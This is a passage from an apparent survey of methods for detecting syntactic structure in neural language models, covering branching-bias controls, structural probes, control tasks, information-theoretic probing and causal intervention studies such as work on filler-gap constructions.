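Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, combined several of these. To get a language that branches the other way, they reversed the word order of English, which keeps the vocabulary and subject matter the same, and trained new language models on it. One published method for extracting trees from BERT, a transformer that reads the whole sentence at once, scored 35.8 on English, the same as a baseline that always branches right. On reversed English it scored 19.5, barely above random trees.

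They then looked for the source of the gap. The extraction procedure still got 26.1 on English and 15.4 on reversed English when random scores replaced BERT's. The network's layout can also create a bias. In GPT-2, each word can draw information only from itself and earlier words. Random attention weights with this restriction gave 20.4 and 13.2, even with an unbiased extraction procedure.

When Li and colleagues used BERT's hidden states and the unbiased procedure, the scores were 24.9 for English and 25.2 for reversed English, compared with about 18.3 for random trees. BERT had therefore learned something about phrases from text, but this raised its score less than 7 points above chance, which the original score of 35.8 did not show. GPT-2 and an LSTM still had gaps of about 2 points between English and reversed English, in opposite directions. These may be partly noise, since GPT-2's score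 varied by about 1.5 points between seeds.

Reversed text is an imperfect control. Ishii and Miyao (2023) point out in *Tree-shape Uncertainty for Analyzing the Inherent Branching Bias of Unsupervised Parsing Models* that reversing a treebank's trees does not guarantee that the text favours the opposite branching direction. For example, a left-branching grammar and a right-branching one can both generate strings such as "ab", "abb" and "abbb". If the original text gives little evidence about branching direction, the reversed text will also give little.

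Ishii and Miyao instead made text that cannot favour either direction. They paired the words of the vocabulary at random, then added a copy of every sentence with the word order reversed and each word replaced by its partner. If "she" is paired with "dog", "chased" with "green" and "the" with "mouse", then the copy of "she chased the mouse" is "the mouse green dog". Any grammar that fits the combined text has a mirror image of the same size that fits equally well, so a consistent direction across runs has to come from the model.

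On neutral text, DIORA's trees had almost no average branching direction. PRPN's trees branched right in every condition, which may help explain why Kim and colleagues found its runs especially consistent. The unsupervised recurrent neural network grammar branched almost entirely to the right on one set of short sentences but leaned left on a set of longer ones. A model's bias can evidently depend on properties of the data such as sentence length, so a measurement on neutral text may not carry over exactly to the real corpus.

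A model may do worse on shuffled text because the words are harder to predict from their neighbours, whether or not it ever used phrases, so shuffled text needs its own baseline. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) measured how uncertain the next word is when only a few neighbouring words are known. With the shortest window, the uncertainty was 5.78 for ordinary text, 6.50 for reversed text and about 7 for text shuffled within small groups of words. With a longer window, the gap between ordinary and reversed text nearly disappeared (2.32 against 2.43), so reversal is a control that disrupts local predictability less than shuffling does.

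Some ways of reversing text also insert a marker into it. To isolate the effect of word order, *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compares the reversed text with text that has the same marker in the same place but keeps the original order.

Experiments on artificial languages offer tighter control than those on natural languages, but the two can give opposite results. In *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) trained small transformers on 192 artificial languages that differed only in word order, and the left-branching languages were generally easier to predict. Similar transformers trained on natural languages showed no clear preference with 5 megabytes of text. With 1,000 megabytes, languages with English's subject-verb-object order were the easiest to predict, and those with Japanese's subject-object-verb order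 were the hardest. Because the architecture was the same, Arzt and colleagues attribute the advantage of English-like languages to the data, including its quality.

The left-branching preference may not come from the architecture alone either. Arzt and colleagues suspect that it partly reflects how predictable words are in sentences without meaning. The ranking of the basic word orders also changed when they doubled the training text from 5 to 10 megabytes.

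Removing one component at a time, as Kuncoro and colleagues did with the stack, can show where an improvement came from. Zhao and Titov tested the compound grammar's sentence vector, which the plain neural grammar lacks, by disconnecting it from each of the three kinds of rule in turn. Disconnecting it from the rules that choose words lowered F1 on newspaper English from 55.7 to 50.7, about the same as the plain grammar's 50.8. Disconnecting it from the rules that combine phrases lowered F1 only to 53.0. Most of the benefit seems to come from a better choice of word classes rather than from direct improvement of the phrase rules.

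Removing a component can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even if that component didn't contain the answer. Yamaki and colleagues' grammar has a few adjustable numbers that control how sharply it prefers some rules to others. Fixing them all at 1 lowered F1 from 64.6 to 23.2. These numbers contain no information about English phrases, but without them the grammar could not learn much from the text.

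### Every learner has a bias

Every learner needs some inductive bias. In the example with "she sings" and "today she", the text favoured one grammar only because the number of phrase symbols was limited. Even a grammar that treats left and right alike is biased toward some trees. Park and Kim argue that maximizing the probability of sentences favours trees that reuse the same few rules, and they found that learned trees contained fewer distinct rules than the treebank's trees for sentences of the same length.

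A bias disqualifies a result only if it would have produced the same finding from different text. For example, a learner could be built to branch consistently but have to learn the direction from text. Chomsky proposed something similar in 1981, a built-in switch for whether heads come first or last. If this learner branches right after training on English and left after training on Japanese, it learned the direction from the text. A researcher could then report the direction as a finding about English, but not the consistency, which was built in.

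Dyer and colleagues accept that a bias like the one they criticized could be reasonable if someone specified how the learner sets the branching direction. They also accept a preference for right-branching trees in a parser meant only to parse English well, but they object to comparing such a parser with models meant to show how children could discover structure in any language.

### When the bias is the hypothesis

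Sometimes researchers want to test the bias itself. A nativist might claim that children need a built-in assumption to learn a construction from what they hear. To test this, researchers can train two models on the same text, one with the assumption and one without. Because the text is the same, any difference in what the models learn is evidence about how useful the assumption is to that kind of learner. It is much weaker evidence about what the text contains. If only the model with the assumption succeeds, the text may lack the necessary information, or the other model may have been unable to extract it.

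A built-in assumption can also improve results by supplying part of the answer. *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020) extracted English trees from language models with and without an explicit preference for right-branching trees. The preference raised F1 by up to ten points. The language models and their training text were the same in both cases, so this gain does not measure anything the models had learned.

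*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested the nativist argument on four constructions that linguists often cite as too rare or too subtle to learn from speech alone. One is the contraction "wanna". English speakers accept "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", although nobody tells children that the second is wrong. Models without built-in syntax did better than chance after only 10 million words, though they improved more slowly than children with more text.

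Yang and colleagues then tried three built-in biases, two specific to language and one more general. The biases substantially improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four constructions, and different biases helped with different ones. If the researchers had measured only overall grammar, they might have concluded that the biases supported the nativist argument, which is about those four constructions.

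A study that compares models with and without a bias should also test a different bias. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a bias drawn from linguistic theory made a model's learning 29% more efficient on average. The model scored 0.755 on a final grammar test, compared with 0.758 without the bias, so the bias sped up learning but did not improve the final score. A bias from an artificial language of interleaved brackets also made learning 29% more efficient. The study therefore gives no reason to think that the linguistic content of the first bias was responsible for the gain.

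To learn what the text contributes, a researcher has to keep the learner fixed and change the text. Yang and colleagues also changed the text, controlling whether it contained direct examples of a construction. Changing the learner and changing the text would answer different questions about phrase heads. Suppose one neural grammar must represent each phrase by a single part, its head, while another may blend the parts. If the first learned subject–verb agreement from fewer sentences, heads would be a useful assumption for learning English. To test whether English leads a learner to use heads, a researcher would train the second grammar on English and, separately, on a matched language without heads.

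## Reading structure out of hidden states with probes

The language models in common use today have no latent variable for a parse tree, so researchers have to look for phrases and their heads in the hidden states. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from those states. A probe could produce the structure by itself even more easily than the extraction procedure that Dyer and colleagues criticized, because it has its own parameters and learns them from annotations of the structure it is supposed to find.

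### Training a probe

"Blind" is an adjective in "love is blind" and a verb in "greed can blind love". To see whether a network's hidden states distinguish the two, a researcher would:

1. take a corpus in which people have marked the part of speech of every word;
2. run the trained network on it, leaving the network's parameters alone, and save each word's hidden state from one layer;
3. train the probe to predict a word's part of speech from that word's hidden state;
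4. test the probe on new sentences.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $A$, adds a vector $b$ and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks that read in both directions, has hidden states of 1,024 numbers. The Penn Treebank has 45 parts of speech, so a linear probe's weight matrix $A$ contains 46,080 parameters. Such a probe tags 97.2% of words correctly.

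*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, John Hewitt's informal guide to a probing method he invented, concedes that a probe tests only a proxy, namely whether the network encodes a property in a form that this probe can extract. A low score may mean that the property is encoded in another form, and a high score doesn't show what the network does with it. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, quotes both warnings from an early probing study.

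### A tree as a set of distances

A part-of-speech probe handles one word at a time, but a parse tree relates all the words of a sentence to one another. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) found a way to look for the whole tree at once. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, and counted the links on the path between each pair of words. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" and "was" have five words between them but are only one link apart. "Store" and "was" are adjacent but four links apart. These distances determine the tree, apart from the direction of its links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

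Hewitt and Manning then asked whether the hidden states have the same geometry. Hidden states also carry information about meaning, topic and much else, so the probe first multiplies them by a matrix $B$, which can discard whatever is irrelevant. The squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ is then

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Training chooses $B$ so that these numbers come as close as possible to the distances $d_T$ in the hand-drawn trees:

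$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

Here $s$ runs over the training sentences and $|s|$ is the length of each.

In "She chased the mouse", "she" and "mouse" depend on "chased", and "the" depends on "mouse". Suppose a network's hidden states are (1, 0, 0, 5) for "she", (0, 0, 0, 2) for "chased", (0, 1, 1, 9) for "the" and (0, 1, 0, 1) for "mouse". The last number encodes something unrelated to syntax, so the best $B$ drops it.

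| Pair of words | Links between them | Squared distance before $B$ | Squared distance after $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| she, chased | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| chased, mouse | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| the, mouse | 1 | 65 | 1 |
| she, mouse | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| chased, the | 2 | 51 | 2 |
| she, the | 3 | 19 | 3 |

Hewitt and Manning get a tree from the distances by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance, known as the minimum spanning tree. This gives the correct tree after the transformation, but would attach "the" to "she" before it.

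The distances don't show which word in a linked pair governs the other. For that, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to make the squared length of each word's transformed vector match the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. In the example, the first matrix happens to give the depths too, since the transformed vectors have squared lengths of 0 for "chased", 1 for "she" and "mouse", and 2 for "the".

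The probe uses squared distances because they worked better in practice, and the geometry suggests why. If a verb has three dependents, each is one link from the verb and two links from the others. With ordinary distances, any two dependents would have to be on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three. With squared distances, the dependents can each be one unit from the verb, at right angles to one another, which makes the squared distance between any two of them 2, as required.

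These are some of the results on the Penn Treebank, as the share of links recovered regardless of direction:

| Source of the tree | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| Link every word to the next one, without a probe | 48.9% |
| Probe on ELMo's word vectors before they receive any context | 26.8% |
| Probe on the same vectors after an untrained recurrent network | 59.8% |
| Probe on ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
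| Probe on BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The most useful comparison is with the untrained network in the third row. It has the same size and design as ELMo's first layer but random parameters, so it mixes information from neighbouring words without having learned anything about English. The 17-point gap between it and ELMo is the part of ELMo's score that depends on training. Hewitt and Manning report no untrained version of BERT, so we can't tell how much of BERT's 82.5% depends on training.

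The trees also take up surprisingly few of the hidden states' 1,024 dimensions. Letting $B$ project the states into more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not recover any more links.

### Did the probe learn it by itself?

Hidden states nearly always reveal which word they belong to. A probe with enough parameters could therefore memorize that "mouse" is a noun, and score well even if the network doesn't encode parts of speech. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this memorization. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags, so "mouse" might always be labeled a preposition. No network could have learned these labels from text, so a probe that predicts them well on new sentences must have memorized them word by word, and could have done the same with real parts of speech.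 Hewitt and Liang call the random version a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Hidden states | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
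| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the large network are equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the large network can learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking it to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. Dropout, which restrains a network by randomly switching off parts of it during training, mostly didn't help.

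Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes on ELMo's second layer are slightly less accurate than probes on its first, and barely more accurate than probes on an untrained network. But the control scores suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there probably relies more on what ELMo has learned about parts of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, mentions such reversals as a reason not to assume that different probes will rank representations in the same order.

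Researchers still rely on the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses it for part-of-speech probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the answer to the worry that a high score reflects the probe's own capacity.

But a control task tests for only one shortcut, which in Hewitt and Liang's version is memorizing individual words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, point to another. Hidden states also carry information about nearby words, so a probe could learn for itself that the word after "can" is usually a verb. A control task that gives each word a random label does not test for this, but one that gives each pair of neighbouring words a random label would come closer.

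*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to design a control for a specific shortcut. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model solve a task when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes still beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so position alone cannot explain their scores.

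Success on a control task also can't be attributed entirely to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective in the study, although a comparison with randomly initialized models had suggested the opposite. The control labels are random, but they depend on the word, which the hidden states encode, so the hidden states contribute to the control score.

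### How much information is there to find?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be weak. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains for an ideal reader of the hidden state. A real probe is never better than the ideal reader, so the uncertainty it leaves, $H_q(T \mid R)$, gives a lower bound:

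$$I(T; R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

The best probe leaves the least uncertainty and so gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity because it penalizes memorization, and speakers have to memorize a great deal about words.

The entropy of English part-of-speech tags, $H(T)$, is 3.61 bits. The best of 50 probes on multilingual BERT's hidden states left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. The best probe on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, left 0.39 bits. Context therefore removed only about 0.16 more bits, or 4.4% of the total. BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better on dependency labels, such as subject and object, but its largest advantage was about 12%, in English. Most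 words are not very ambiguous, so a part-of-speech probe can score well without learning much about syntax in context.

Pimentel and colleagues then prove that, by their own measure, BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence does. BERT almost certainly never gives two different sentences identical hidden states, so someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from them. In the same way, an encrypted novel contains all the information about its plot. This result is awkward for the measure, because the untrained network in Hewitt and Manning's comparison would score as high as ELMo, provided that it also gave different sentences different hidden states. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about the language but nothing about the network.

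The definition leaves out how easily a probe can extract the information. In Basque, BERT's hidden states left more uncertainty about parts of speech than fastText's vectors did (0.36 bits against 0.29). Perfect probes could not produce this result, because BERT's hidden states also reveal which word each belongs to, and fastText's vectors contain nothing more than that. The information was present in BERT's hidden states but harder for the probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying ease of extraction but do not define it.

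As a control, Hewitt and Liang changed the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues replaced the hidden states. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two kinds of control are equivalent if both are random. This helps with choosing a probe, but it doesn't settle how easy extraction has to be before we credit the network with the structure.

### Restricting the probe

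Limiting the probe is one way to make "easy to extract" precise. Hewitt and Manning's matrix can only rotate, stretch and flatten the space of hidden states, so a good score supports a specific claim about the geometry of that space. They acknowledged that a deep network would almost certainly recover more links, but it would not test that claim. A poor score, however, may reflect the choice of limit. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, larger probes found dependency links more accurately than a simple one even after tuning for selectivity, so ELMo may encode some information about trees in a less direct form. *Probing Classifiers* describes the compromise of reporting accuracy for a range of probes from simple to complex.

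The strictest limit on a probe is to give it no trained parameters. In *Perturbed Masking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) masked one word in BERT's input, then masked a second word as well, and measured how much the hidden state for the first word changed. A large change suggests that BERT relies on the second word when predicting the first. From these measurements they built trees that were significantly better than simple baselines. Because this method trains no probe, the trees can't have been learned by a probe from a treebank, but the procedure that turns the measurements into trees can still be biased.

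Even a well-controlled probe may reveal little about how a model handles grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found that a model's score on syntactic probes does not predict its performance on tests that compare grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. *Holmes: A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models* probes many models and finds that those with the design behind today's chatbots score lower than models like BERT. One likely reason is that, like GPT-2, they read from left to right. The hidden state for "love" at the start of a sentence can't reflect whether "is blind" or "your neighbour" follows, so a lower score on this benchmark need not mean less knowledge of grammar.

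### Which words are the heads?

Hewitt and Manning chose to probe for distances partly to avoid arbitrary decisions about heads, such as whether the preposition or the noun is the head of "from the room". Using distances only partly avoids these decisions, because the choice of head still affects the distances. In "chased the cat from the room", if "room" is the head of the phrase, it is one link from the verb and "from" is two links away. If "from" is the head, these distances are swapped. A researcher can therefore train a probe on each analysis and see which one fits the hidden states better.

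In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) used probes to compare two schemes for drawing dependency trees in 13 languages. Universal Dependencies links content words, such as nouns and verbs, directly to one another, which makes trees more alike across languages. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies gives more importance to function words, such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", the content-word scheme makes "chased" the root and attaches "room" to it. The function-word scheme makes "has" the root and puts "from" between "chased" and "room". This makes its tree taller, with four links on the longest path down from the root (has, chased, from, room, the), compared with two in the other tree.

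Kulmizev and colleagues trained distance and depth probes on multilingual BERT and on a separate ELMo model for each language. They combined the two probes' predictions into a directed tree by letting a word govern only words that the depth probe placed farther from the root, then choosing the tree whose links had the smallest total distance. They scored the trees by the percentage of words with the correct governor.

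On average the content-word trees were easier to recover. The preference appeared from BERT's third layer and ELMo's second. In BERT it reached 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe could use a weighted average of all the layers. The languages differed a great deal:

| Language | Share of prepositions and postpositions | Average tree height, content-word scheme | Average tree height, function-word scheme | Which trees were easier to recover from BERT |
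|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25% | 4.40 | 8.18 | Content-word, by 10 points or more in the best layers |
| Italian | 14% | 4.21 | 6.28 | Content-word, by 10 points or more in the best layers |
| Chinese | 5% | 4.30 | 6.56 | Content-word, clearly |
| Korean | 2% | 3.86 | 4.07 | Neither clearly |
| Finnish | 2% | 3.42 | 4.22 | Function-word slightly, but hardly at all in the best layers |
| Basque | 2% | 3.49 | 4.18 | Function-word, less so in the best layers |
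| Turkish | 3% | 3.01 | 3.37 | Function-word, less so in the best layers |

Kulmizev and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the difference. It stayed almost the same when they cut every treebank to the size of the smallest, 3,664 sentences. The function-word trees were also not harder to learn in general. Ordinary parsers, whose training could adjust BERT's own parameters, found the correct governor for 89.9% of words with the content-word scheme and 89.6% with the function-word scheme.

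They also considered whether the function-word scheme makes prepositions harder to attach. Under that scheme, a probe has to determine whether "from" attaches to "chased" or "the cat", whereas in the content-word scheme "from" attaches to "room". But the content-word scheme requires the same choice for "room", and the probe's accuracy on nouns did not fall by a matching amount. That makes it seem more likely that the preference reflects the hidden states.

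Tree height is harder to rule out as an explanation for the content-word advantage. Across the languages, the advantage correlated at 0.82 with how much taller the function-word trees were. A structural probe has to match the tree distance between every pair of words, and these distances tend to be longer in taller trees. An ordinary parser only has to find each word's governor, which could be why it did about equally well with both schemes.

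Structural probes may do better on flatter trees whatever the network has learned. This would explain the overall advantage for trees built around content words, and also why that advantage is missing in Korean, Finnish, Basque and Turkish, where the two schemes give trees of similar height. These exceptions therefore don't help to separate the tree-height explanation from the hypothesis that the networks organize sentences around content words. BERT's lowest layers don't show the preference, which counts somewhat against the tree-height explanation, although differences between schemes may be hard to see where a probe recovers little of either tree.

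Running both probes on an untrained network would be a more decisive control. So would flattening the trees in a way that no linguist would defend, such as by attaching every "the" to the verb. If the probe recovered those trees more easily than the originals, flatness alone could explain the preference.

Even a preference that survived these controls would be weak evidence for a theory of syntax. The function-word treebanks were converted from the content-word ones, so hidden states that determine a sentence's tree in one scheme also determine it in the other. The networks could differ only in which tree is easier to extract. The result also seems at odds with the neural grammar of Kuncoro and colleagues, which favoured the preposition as the head of prepositional phrases. The two experiments measured different things in different networks, but a linguist could cite whichever one supported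 their own view of which word is the head.

### Structure and the cues to it

*Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021), by two members of the same team, calls the comparison a cautionary tale because the choice of scheme directly affects conclusions about a model. It also distinguishes syntactic structure from coding properties, which probing studies tend to conflate. Syntactic structure is the abstract hierarchy that constrains how the meanings of words combine. Coding properties are the visible means by which a language partly expresses that structure, such as word order, function words and endings.

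Their example is the Finnish sentence "koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta", which means "the dog chased the cat from the room". Both versions have a subject, an object and a modifier of place. English marks the first two by their position and the third with "from". Finnish marks all three with endings, so the words can move around without changing roles. A good score on "from" in English may show only that a model has learned about prepositions, while in Finnish the model would need to learn about an ending instead. This also explains why the two dependency schemes differ so little in Finnish, which has few function words for them to treat differently.

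Probes can find syntax trees in models trained without normal word order. Kulmizev and Nivre describe an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on sentences with scrambled words. A dependency probe recovered trees with considerable accuracy, even from a model whose training sentences were words drawn at random according to their frequency. That model can't have learned English word order, so the probe must have used other information, such as the identity and position of the words, together with what it learned from the treebank.

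A model that ignores one cue, such as word order, does not necessarily lack syntax either. English speakers can work out who is chasing whom in "chases the cats the dog" because only "the dog" agrees with "chases". Kulmizev and Nivre therefore think that tests based on scrambled word order cannot show that a model is insensitive to syntax.

### What "represents" can mean

Researchers often summarize a successful probe by saying that the model represents syntax. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, the philosopher Tommi Buder-Gröndahl argues that this claim is trivially true on some readings and trivially false on others, and that an informative reading is hard to find.

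| "The model represents parse trees" could mean | Is it informative? |
|---|---|
| Its hidden states contain enough information to work out the tree | No. By Pimentel and colleagues' proof, this is true of any model that keeps different sentences apart |
| A simple function, fitted on some sentences, recovers the trees of others | Yes, if the score is well above that of an untrained network and suitable controls |
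| The model uses that information when it predicts words | Yes, but a probe cannot show it. A researcher has to change the hidden states and see what happens |
| It stores symbols for phrases and applies rules to them, as in a textbook grammar | Hardly. Nothing in a network's definition mentions such symbols |

The second reading is the one probes can support, and how informative it is depends on what counts as simple. The third is closer to what most people seem to mean by "represents". In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) defends a reading of this kind, arguing that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state is the common cause of all the behaviour the rule explains. A model could qualify if it used one mechanism for agreement in every sentence, but not if it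 had memorized a separate answer for each verb.

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* uses "represent" differently, for the relation between a whole model and its target. Ruyant denies that this target is the structure of natural language and proposes that it is a class of appropriate text that the model's makers have defined. A researcher could accept this and still find parse trees in the hidden states, because Ruyant's claim is about the target of the whole model, not the information in its hidden states.

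All the readings in the table also depend on the assumption that the trees to look for are the ones linguists draw. In *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (2024), Buder-Gröndahl applied the method of Wu and colleagues to BERT and compared the resulting structures with Universal Dependencies. They differed in several major ways that did not correspond to anything in linguistic theory. Buder-Gröndahl therefore asks whether human grammar is the right analogy for interpreting BERT. A probe trained on a treebank could not have led to that question, because its output can only take the form of the treebank's annotations.

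## Testing hidden structure by intervention

A hidden state can contain information that the network never uses. Suppose a small network uses two coordinates of its hidden state to record whether the subject is plural, but computes the next word from only the first. A probe could read the property from either coordinate equally well. To find out which one the network uses, a researcher has to change each separately and see whether the network still predicts "are".

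### Swapping part of a hidden state

The usual way to do this is an interchange intervention, which takes the new value from another sentence:

1. Run the network on a base sentence, such as "The key to the cabinets", after which it should predict "is".
2. Run it on a source sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinets", after which it should predict "are".
3. Run it on the base sentence again, but at one layer and one word, replace part of the hidden state with the same part from the source.
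4. Check whether the prediction changes to "are".

The copied part has to be small for the result to mean much, because copying the last word's entire hidden state from the last layer would always produce the source's prediction, whatever the network represents. It also helps to test a source that should make no difference. If the part records the subject's number, copying it from "The key to the cabinet" should leave the prediction "is" unchanged.

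The same method would help with the verb phrases in Kuncoro and colleagues' neural grammar. A researcher could replace the object's vector, and separately the verb's, just before the composition function combines them, and compare how much each replacement changes the grammar's next action. Unlike an attention weight, this comparison accounts for the gate and the vectors' lengths.

A property need not have a coordinate of its own, so researchers often look for a direction in the space of hidden states. Distributed alignment search does this by training. Let $h$ be the base's hidden state, $s$ the source's, and $a$ a vector of length 1. The intervention replaces $h$ with

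$$h' = h + (a \cdot s - a \cdot h)\,a$$

The product $a \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends in the direction of $a$. The formula replaces the base's value in that direction with the source's and leaves the base's components perpendicular to $a$ unchanged.

For example, let $a$ = (0.6, 0.8), $h$ = (2, 1) and $s$ = (1, 8). Then $a \cdot h$ = 2 and $a \cdot s$ = 7, so

$$h' = (2, 1) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5)$$

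The new state has the source's value of 7 along $a$. In the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), it keeps the base's value of −1 instead of taking the source's value of 4. If the network predicts "are" whenever the value along $a$ is above 5, the intervention changes "is" to "are". Copying only the source's first coordinate would give (1, 1), which has a value of 1.4 along $a$, so the network would still predict "is".

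A researcher finds $a$ by applying the intervention to many pairs of sentences and adjusting $a$ to raise the probability of the word that the hypothesis predicts. The network's own parameters stay fixed. Because $a$ is fitted to produce the predicted result, only success on new sentences counts as evidence.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Many hypotheses involve several variables and a claim about how they interact. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the two pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair match ($B_1$), checks whether those in the second pair match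 ($B_2$), and then compares the two results.

Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so that the answer is "no". If someone reaches into the algorithm and changes $B_2$ to "match", the answer becomes "yes". The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the part of the network that corresponds to a variable always has the same effect as changing the variable itself. Formally,

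$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network produces the same output as the algorithm.

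The definition can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. A second algorithm might check the first pair, then ignore the result and work out the final answer from all four objects. A probe would find the result of the check in a network that worked this way, but changing that result would not affect the answer.

### Do questions and clefts share a mechanism?

In "I wonder who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes at the start of the clause. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. In many theories, all filler-gap constructions share a common analysis, although each has its own peculiarities. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used distributed alignment search to test whether language models process these constructions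 alike.

They studied three models from the open Pythia series, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The results were similar, and the figures below are for the smallest. The sentences came from templates for seven constructions and two controls:

| Construction | First sentence | Second sentence | Next word after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | full stop / him |
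| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | full stop / him |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | question mark / him |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | full stop / the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it |
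| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | full stop / the boy |
| Control: agreement | The boy that the man liked | The boys that the man liked | is / are |
| Control: type of verb | Last night some man ran | Yesterday that boy liked | full stop / him |

Other versions used a thing as the filler instead of a person ("what" for "who") or added a clause ("I know who the nurse said that the man liked"). The agreement control also links two distant words, but without a gap. In the verb control, the next words are the same as in the embedded questions, but because "ran" takes no object. If a direction learned from questions did nothing except make a full stop more likely, it should work on this control too.

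To measure transfer, Boguraev and colleagues trained a direction on some constructions and applied it to others. Let $w_s$ be the next word that fits the source and $w_b$ the one that fits the base, with probabilities $p$ before the intervention and $p'$ after it. The score is

$$\log \frac{p(w_b)}{p(w_s)} + \log \frac{p'(w_s)}{p'(w_b)}$$

Suppose that after "I wonder if the man liked" a model gives "him" a probability of 0.2 and a full stop 0.02, and that the intervention changes these to 0.03 and 0.3. "Him" was 10 times as likely as the full stop before the intervention, and the full stop is 10 times as likely as "him" after it. The score is the sum of the natural logarithms of these two ratios, 2.3 + 2.3 = 4.6. The score used at each position in the sentence was the highest from any layer.

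In the first experiment they trained on all the constructions but one and tested on the one they had left out. In single-clause sentences, transfer to the left-out constructions was significantly higher than to either control at every position. Their regression implies these average scores:

| Construction in the training set | Same animacy as in training | At the filler | At the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
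| Yes | Yes | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| No | Yes | 2.0 | 10.8 |
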